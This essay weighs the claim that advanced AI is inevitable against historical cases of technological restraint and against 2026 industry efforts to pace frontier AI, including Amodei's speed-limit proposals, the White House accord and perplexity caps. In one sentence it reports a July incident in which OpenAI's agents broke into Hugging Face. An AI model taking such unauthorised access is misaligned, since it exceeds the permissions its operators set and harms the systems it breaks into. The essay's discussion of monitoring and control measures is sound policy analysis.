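The ozone treaty is the clearest success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. They have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. Manufacturers soon had substitutes, and scientists can detect violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

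American controls on encryption had neither of these advantages. Vermeer (2024) presents them as a warning in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which let strangers exchange secret messages, and the National Security Agency feared losing the ability to read foreign communications. For about two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. But banks and online shops came to need it, anyone could copy the software, and the controls largely collapsed around 2000.

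Barnett and his co-founders cite the same history and say the controls collapsed within five years. Vermeer's longer account supports them less, because the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users still got it. But the delay also did harm. American software companies lost customers abroad, and the weakened "export-grade" encryption left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

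The ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the convention has no inspectors and a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Yet a rival's cheating does not always force others to follow. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not go back to them when it suspected Soviet cheating. It had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones.

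Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether a technology can be held back, because they have no substitute. Attempts to stop them failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to one of the 43 works on nuclear history's lessons for AI reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Secrecy didn't work either, since Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project.

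Governments did much better at limiting the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that dozens could have built one, but only ten ever acquired it, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Many of the countries that held back also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

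Human cloning is the best example of a technology that people have so far stopped. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Breeders now clone polo ponies, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, although no binding worldwide treaty does. Cloning a person would also be dangerous. When Chinese researchers first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants.

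The record on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, is less clean. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known of the plan and had not stopped it. Vermeer contrasts this with the voluntary pause of 1974 on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories everywhere observed it, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on rules for resuming. The researchers were few then, and they were arguing about a narrow question of safety. Heritable editing also raises ethical questions, on which far more people disagree. (Five Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar while their government was building up its biological weapons.)

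The newest case is mirror-image bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life could come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such a bacterium, warned that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognize it. They asked researchers not to build one, though they thought doing so would take at least a decade. Nobody could have built one in the two years since, so the fact that none exists is little evidence that the warning worked. But the scientists gave up a research goal before there was an industry to defend it, when doing so is easiest.

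Barnett and his co-founders can fairly point out that none of these cases shows a lasting stop to a technology that offered a very large, quick advantage and had no substitute. But only nuclear weapons clearly met both conditions, so the founders' rule rests on very few cases.

### How much people have given up

A better test would need more cases of strong temptation. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for people who could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them.

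Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three cases of holding back a technology. One is solar geoengineering, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Another is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. The third is nuclear power, which some countries gave up, losing a lot of money and many lives as a result.

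Korzekwa doubts that any one party could have collected these enormous sums. Pfizer would not have earned trillions of dollars from a vaccine that arrived a month earlier. An AI company can charge for what its model does, so the temptation to build AI is probably harder to resist.

The same research suggests that a less careful rival won't necessarily win. A head start in skill can matter more than looser rules, at least for a while. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

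Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives examples of delayed technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial diseases were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". The examples support that, but they also show that a delay can be a terrible mistake. Grace's most useful point is that people who decide they can't hold a technology back forever often treat any shorter delay as worthless. Shorter delays can matter a great deal, as the eleven-year delay in developing penicillin did to the people who died during it.

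Maas gives a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but says many need much more investigation. Some look doubtful. One entry attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, when poor batteries must have had a lot to do with it. Maas is more convincing about why people underestimate restraint. People remember the atomic bomb, but few have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because nobody built it. And when a state abandons a project because of its risks, historians may assume it would never have worked. But someone collecting such cases can also make the opposite mistake and count an abandoned project as restraint when it was simply too expensive.

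### Drago against the founders of Mechanize

The Mechanize essay lists the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations converged on. In a section-by-section reply, Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long paved roads but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals. Drago answers that they could have used handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead. This is good evidence against the claim that societies always adopt an efficient solution once they know of it. It's weaker evidence about a race, because no neighbour with carts was threatening to overrun these societies before the Spaniards arrived and brought wheeled transport.

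The two sides disagree less about substitutes than they seem to. Barnett and his co-founders argue that societies could restrict nuclear power only because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. Drago replies that people can also create a substitute on purpose. For example, governments subsidized solar panels for years while coal was much cheaper, manufacturers learned by making more of them, and the price of panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. Drago's claim that renewables produce "close to half" of the world's electricity is a little exaggerated. They produced about a third in 2025, and "close to half" is nearer to their share of generating capacity. They also haven't stopped anyone from burning coal. But they show that a society with a few decades to act can change which technologies become cheap.

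Drago doesn't discuss cloning, the one case that the Mechanize essay treats as an apparent exception. The essay's explanation is that cloning's benefits would come slowly, which is plausible, and the same is true of gene editing. But this means that people can refuse a technology for at least a generation when its benefits are slow to arrive, even though they know roughly how to build it. That narrows the essay's claim from nearly all technologies to those with a quick and overwhelming advantage.

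Drago's most serious charge, that nothing could refute the claim, rests on this narrowing. The claim's defenders can say that a technology arrived because its advantage made it inevitable, or that it didn't arrive because the advantage was too small. The charge is fair whenever people judge the advantage after they know the outcome. It is also fair against the bare prediction that advanced AI will come some day, because no period of restraint is long enough to disprove that.

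The narrower rule can be tested, though, if somebody rates the advantage in advance. Rivals would provide evidence against it if several of them left a technology alone for decades even though they knew how to build it, expected it to give them a quick and decisive advantage, and had no substitute for it. Sweden comes fairly close, since it was neutral, had an advanced nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s, and gave it up in the 1960s. But one country's refusal doesn't stop a weapon that others already have. The rule would be seriously weakened if the United States and China both held back for twenty years from AI systems they could build, and could verify each other's restraint. A six-month pause would hardly affect it, since the rule allows for delay.

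Drago counts the Moon landings and even the modern AI industry as steering, because people chose to pay for them before they were profitable. But if every deliberate investment counts, no historical evidence could refute the claim that people steer technology. A more informative test would be whether people changed the order in which technologies were developed, or the form they took, when a different course was more profitable. Solar power passes that test for at least its first few decades.

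### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. Its supporters accept that both dangerous and protective technologies may arrive eventually, but argue that it matters which comes first.

Suppose engineered viruses will become easy to make in 2032, but the air filters and fast vaccines that could stop an outbreak won't be in place until 2037. The world would be exposed for five years. If people delayed the danger by two years and brought the defences forward by three, the gap would close, even though both technologies would still arrive. An accelerationist can reply that speeding up everything would also help. If all the work went twice as fast from the start of 2027, the danger would arrive in mid-2029 and the defences in 2032, so the gap would shrink to two and a half years. That works only if the work on defences can go twice as fast,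 and that work includes installing filters in millions of buildings.

Vitalik Buterin's version is "d/acc", which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, which might itself be the danger. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines people stopping a pandemic in 2042 with pocket air testers, filtered air and published vaccine recipes that any modern hospital could follow. He doubts that slowing down can work for ever, because whoever finds the most deniable way to cheat will get ahead, but he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

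Buterin found one objection to this plan especially compelling. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't time to build the defences unless somebody also slows the dangerous technology. Buterin's first step would be legal liability, possibly including liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit each week, and the permit would cover every chip or none. Until an emergency, this would barely affect developers. But Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe and will probably be exempt from most safety rules, so the plan depends on militaries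 agreeing to buy chips that outsiders can switch off.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps companies fix them but also helps criminals exploit them. In such cases a developer can still give defenders access first.

Drago wants to steer AI towards tools that make workers more productive, and towards powerful systems with a narrow purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Drago hopes that tools for individuals will improve faster than systems that replace whole jobs, because the tools will have more customers. But people can buy them only while they have an income, so the steering has to happen early. Drago was also relying on AI agents being weak, as they were in 2025, and they have since become much better at long tasks.

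### Where AI falls

The size of the advantage AI offers supports the inevitability claim. AI promises military power, as nuclear weapons did, but unlike them it also makes money in ordinary markets. Maas found that past restraint was easier when any payoff from a technology was distant and uncertain, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Many AI companies compete, and they have something to sell at every stage. Of Maas's conditions, only public dislike has become more favourable to restraint since he wrote in 2022. The advantage would disappear, though, if developers believed they would lose control of what they built. Grace compares a superintelligence that would probably destroy the world to any other useless machine that nobody bothers to make.

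The lack of substitutes supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Nothing else offers what a system that could do any intellectual job would offer, and a narrow system like AlphaFold would not make up for a military disadvantage. But narrow systems might deliver a good part of the medical benefits, which makes steering more promising than the military comparison suggests. Whether substitutes exist also affects how much a precedent shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the international ban on blinding laser weapons as an example of preventing a dangerous new technology, but armies gave up little by accepting that ban because they had plenty of other weapons.

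Chips and data centres are the best reason to think that governments could restrain AI. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Hatz describes how several researchers compare chips to enriched uranium, as a physical ingredient that inspectors can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest models. But inspectors would need access to what the computers are doing because, as Korzekwa points out, a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspections would also fail if better techniques let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, and Vermeer warns that the history of encryption would then be the more relevant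 precedent.

The case for inevitability is stronger for software, because a thief can copy a finished model but not a uranium plant. The thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale. AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, and most of the cases here fit that claim. So governments have a better chance of restraining a dangerous system before anyone has trained it.

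They would also need to decide how the restraint ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly explain how a single country can leave. That suits a permanent ban, but most people who want to slow AI want development to resume once it is safer. Asilomar is a better model for them, since the scientists stopped, agreed on precautions and went back to work. However, it involved a small profession with little money at stake, which isn't true of AI.

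Finally, AI may require a higher standard of success. Historians can call nuclear non-proliferation a success even though ten countries have acquired the bomb, because each new arsenal added to the danger without making catastrophe certain. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a policy that limited AI only as well as non-proliferation has limited nuclear weapons would fail, unless it delayed the first such system long enough for developers to make it safe.

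## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In 2026 some of the people who build frontier AI asked for more time to make it safe. Their campaign is an ongoing test of the inevitability claim. If the premise about rivals is right, no company will slow down alone or together with companies it distrusts.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, so that a slowdown would be possible if AI advanced faster than its developers could handle. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers did not want anyone to slow down yet.

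Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Jack Clark, who earlier in the year had summed up Bostrom's paper on superintelligence as "so we should go for it", also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, though it committed neither company to anything.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he asked the industry to start slowing down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and thought all frontier companies should act as if it had happened to them.

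Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Bostrom's formula, he is arguing that the share of risk that safety work can remove each year was close to zero in 2023 and has since become large. That would explain why he could sensibly ask for a delay after opposing one in 2023.

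Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. That step matters for the other two because a company has little reason to hold back if it can't check whether its competitors are doing the same.

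Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported the essay within hours, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did not. The prisoner's dilemma helps explain the endorsements, because both players in it prefer shared restraint to a race and lose nothing by saying so. Altman could welcome an agreement to develop AI more slowly and still believe, as he had told Musk in 2015, that nobody can stop humanity from developing it.

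Trump dismissed the idea. "Washington called it a hoax," Parekh writes. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that companies were free to slow down without the government's help. That is a fair answer to an executive who complains about the speed of his own company, but it doesn't address Amodei's stated reason for asking, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

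On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor check it again. An independent committee of the board should ensure that the problems they find are fixed.

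These are sensible precautions, and they partly cover Amodei's first step. None of them limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may develop it. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies agreed to keep meeting to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning them into law.

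### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on what such a law might contain. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the companies' models and could block their training or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company could not train or deploy a model whose capabilities crossed a set threshold without matching gains in safety.

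Amodei would also let the states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he disagrees with the view, roughly Biilmann's, that liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, a commentator who usually finds Amodei too optimistic, agrees with him on both points.

The most unusual part of the proposal would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors.

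The Straits Times also reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. To estimate roughly how much difference the wait would make, suppose that researchers need 240 days to build a better model alone and 120 days with the newest model's help.

| Wait before the newest model may help | Days to build the next model |
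|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 14 days | 127 |
| 60 days | 150 |
| 90 days | 165 |

The 14-day wait adds only a week, because the researchers keep working during it. Even a week is an overestimate, since they would still have the previous model to help them.

However, the rule would slow development more if self-improvement sped up. If each model could build the next in a day, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 new generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow only four. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without people but might be able to "in the near future", and the wait is meant for that situation. For the wait to work, someone would have to distinguish research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable, but teaching a model to follow instructions reliably does both.

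Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The company says that no incident caused the delay and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

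Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so the delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead. But the extra work should still make Anthropic's models safer, even if nobody else slows down.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman added that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards and became more capable themselves, in a statement quoted in *Sam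 Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) calls a limit that rises only after a successful safety test a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since such a limit can hold a company back for years. But Downes would be right if each company set its own limit and judged its own safety tests.

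Any limit needs a unit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and there are N pieces, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

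perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a model whose perplexity on some standard text is below 4 until they can reliably monitor their existing models, and then to lower the limit to 3.9.

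Pachocki also published OpenAI's record of progress on pretraining loss, although this showed competitors where the company stood. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did the same on 4 December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says he thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which accounts for much of a model's capability. He adds that a company could manipulate its loss, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

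Ivanov estimates the size of that gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using an equation fitted to 19 open-weight reasoning models to predict each model's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so under a limit on perplexity, progress would continue at about 52 percent of that rate (margin of error 35 to 75 percent), and an advance that now takes one year would take nearly two.

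This is probably the most that such a limit could achieve, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' unpublished models. Cheating could be very easy, because a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however intelligent it was. Even so, halving the pace would be a large slowdown compared with anything else proposed in 2026.

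None of these people wants to stop AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He has therefore kept much of the claim that AI is inevitable and most of the claim that it is beneficial. But he and Altman have given up Andreessen's idea that faster is better.

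### Objections to pacing

Competitors who agree to hold back a product are usually breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

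The customers have a point, since they pay for better models and a cartel could use safety as an excuse. But the suit exposes a weakness in Sacks's reply. If companies are allowed to slow down separately but not to agree to do it together, their only option is the kind of restraint that is futile according to the premise about rivals. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limits on every frontier company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

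Other critics suspect the leaders of trying to lock in their lead, since the company in front would stay there if every company slowed down equally. Karpf, who objected that Anthropic was already winning the race, adds that it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. This explanation fits the proposed law better than what Anthropic has done so far, because a delay that affects only Anthropic gives its rivals six weeks to catch up. Under the law, a newcomer could grow freely until it came near the frontier, where it would face the same thresholds as the leaders and might struggle to pass them.

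The stock market's reaction has made the companies' motives harder to judge. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may think that a careful company is worth more, or that a six-week delay hardly matters. One morning's prices are too little evidence to settle the question, especially as rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

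Critics in China say that pacing is a Cold War tactic, and Amodei gives them some grounds for suspicion. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A country has little reason to slow down if others insist that it finish second. Amodei can answer that, without an agreement, the United States has only as much time for safety work as its lead gives it. He also welcomes the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest beginning that requires little trust between the two sides.

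Some of the people who fear AI most think Amodei is asking for too little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier as part of a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract talented staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this pushes others to race too, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

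Pacing can appeal even to an accelerationist who fears a backlash like the one against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Suppose pacing would delay AI's benefits by one year and a backlash would delay them by twenty. Pacing then brings the benefits sooner on average if it lowers the chance of a backlash by more than 5 percentage points. Someone could accept this argument without thinking that AI might kill everyone, or even that it is likely to hurt many people.

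### Measures of the pace

The available figures show no slowdown in the industry as a whole. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported that the model scored 174 on the group's index of general capability, up from the previous record of 169. That score was ahead of the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same that month.

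Training had also sped up. METR calculated from Pachocki's published figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited AI that improves AI with a leap in its Gemini models. The next day, Amodei asked for a speed limit on that process. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had backed pacing in September.

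Spending also continued to rise. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, twice as much as a year earlier. On the day its president signed the White House accord, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion.

These figures are better evidence about the first half of the year than about the promises made in the second half. Companies order chips long before they use them, and the models released in November were well into development when Amodei wrote his first essay. The delay to Anthropic's next model will not show up in any index until 2027. The clearest delays so far are Anthropic's and those at OpenAI, which paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

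The voters who went furthest to restrain the industry had other reasons. On 3 November, residents of ten American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers. They sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

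These votes count against the belief that the public can only adapt to AI, since people in small towns refused some of the buildings AI requires. They are weak evidence that anyone can slow the frontier, because a company that one town turns away can build in another. If enough places refuse, construction will become slower and more expensive, but that would delay medical AI systems as much as dangerous ones.

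On 5 December 2026 the various measures stood as follows.

| Measure | What has happened | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Nobody |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun working with them | Anthropic alone |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | In effect until at least January | Anthropic alone |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment | Anthropic alone |
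| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposed, with no agreed figure | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed to Congress | The government, if they became law |
| Restrictions on data centers | Voters have backed nearly all of them | Local authorities |

Anthropic could reverse any of its steps at any time, and Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Only Congress could impose the same pace on all American companies. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes in a second post on the essay, and calls for new restrictions are growing. But Trump has resisted new rules on AI safety and could veto a bill, so its supporters would need his agreement or a two-thirds vote in each house.

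## Whether inevitability would justify acceptance

Suppose attempts to slow frontier AI fail and superintelligence is inevitable. That would not settle when it arrives, who builds and owns it, what form it takes or what safeguards it has. A company might release it in 2028 after a week of tests, or in 2040 after ten years of them, or an army might build it in secret. Barnett and his co-founders would answer that competition also determines its form. But they concede that governments may be able to delay it, and the evidence from multiple discovery is weakest on these details.

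"Accept" can also mean either believing that something will happen or approving of it. Someone who accepts that winter is coming may still dislike the cold and buy firewood. Proof that advanced AI is inevitable would be a reason to accept it only in the first sense.

### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers called similar reasoning the lazy argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would never do anything. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, from 44 BC. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

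Cicero also reports the reply of Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC who believed in fate himself. Chrysippus pointed out that some events depend on others. Laius could not be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with a woman, and a wrestler can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, a patient's fated recovery may depend on a doctor coming. So even if an outcome is certain, it doesn't follow that it will happen whether or not anyone acts.

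The founders of Mechanize think AI will arrive because people build it, and that so many people want to build it that no single builder matters. But fewer people are working to make its arrival safe. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), by a researcher who was moving to the evaluator METR, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If so, the competition that makes AI's arrival more certain also makes AI less likely to be safe.

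### A certain arrival with an uncertain result

Much can depend on preparation even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, as an invented example shows. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if nobody prepares. Each year of ordinary safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and a year of double effort does as much as two ordinary years.

| Years until arrival | No safety work | Ordinary effort | Double effort |
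|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 7.0% | 2.4% |

Superintelligence arrives in every cell of the table, but the risk in the worst case is about eight times the risk in the best. Even if nobody could change the arrival date, people could still choose how hard to work on safety beforehand. With five years left, doubling that effort would cut the risk from 11.8 to 7 percent.

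Certainty also makes preparation more valuable. Five years of ordinary safety work lowers the risk by 8.2 percentage points if superintelligence is sure to arrive. If there were only an even chance of it ever being built, the same work would lower the overall risk by 4.1 points, because half the time nobody would need it. So people who are sure that superintelligence is coming have twice as much reason to fund safety work as people who think the chance is even.

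Someone could object that safety work achieves nothing until the system exists, in which case every cell in the table should be 20 percent. That may be true, but it is a claim about alignment and needs its own evidence. An accelerationist could also object that people die during a long wait. This is a reason to prefer the upper rows, but not to stay in the left-hand column.

Inevitability would justify giving up only the attempt to ban superintelligence permanently. If such a ban is bound to fail, campaigners would do better to put their money and political support into safeguards.

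### "Someone else would build it anyway"

People who work on a technology they think is dangerous often say that someone else would build it if they didn't. They are making a factual claim, that their own work changes little, and a moral claim, that this removes their responsibility.

In a passage that Drago quotes, Barnett and his co-founders write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. This means they accept that their work can change when the revolution happens, which makes it hard for them to claim credit for the benefits while denying responsibility for the harm. Their work saves no lives if others would do it just as soon, and if it does bring cures forward, it also brings the dangers forward and leaves less time to prepare.

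How much one company can change when advanced AI arrives depends mainly on its lead. If the leading company stopped and nothing else changed, the delay would be at most the time its closest rival needs to catch up, which is usually a few months among American companies. The delay might be longer if the rival was hurrying only because of the leader or was copying its methods.

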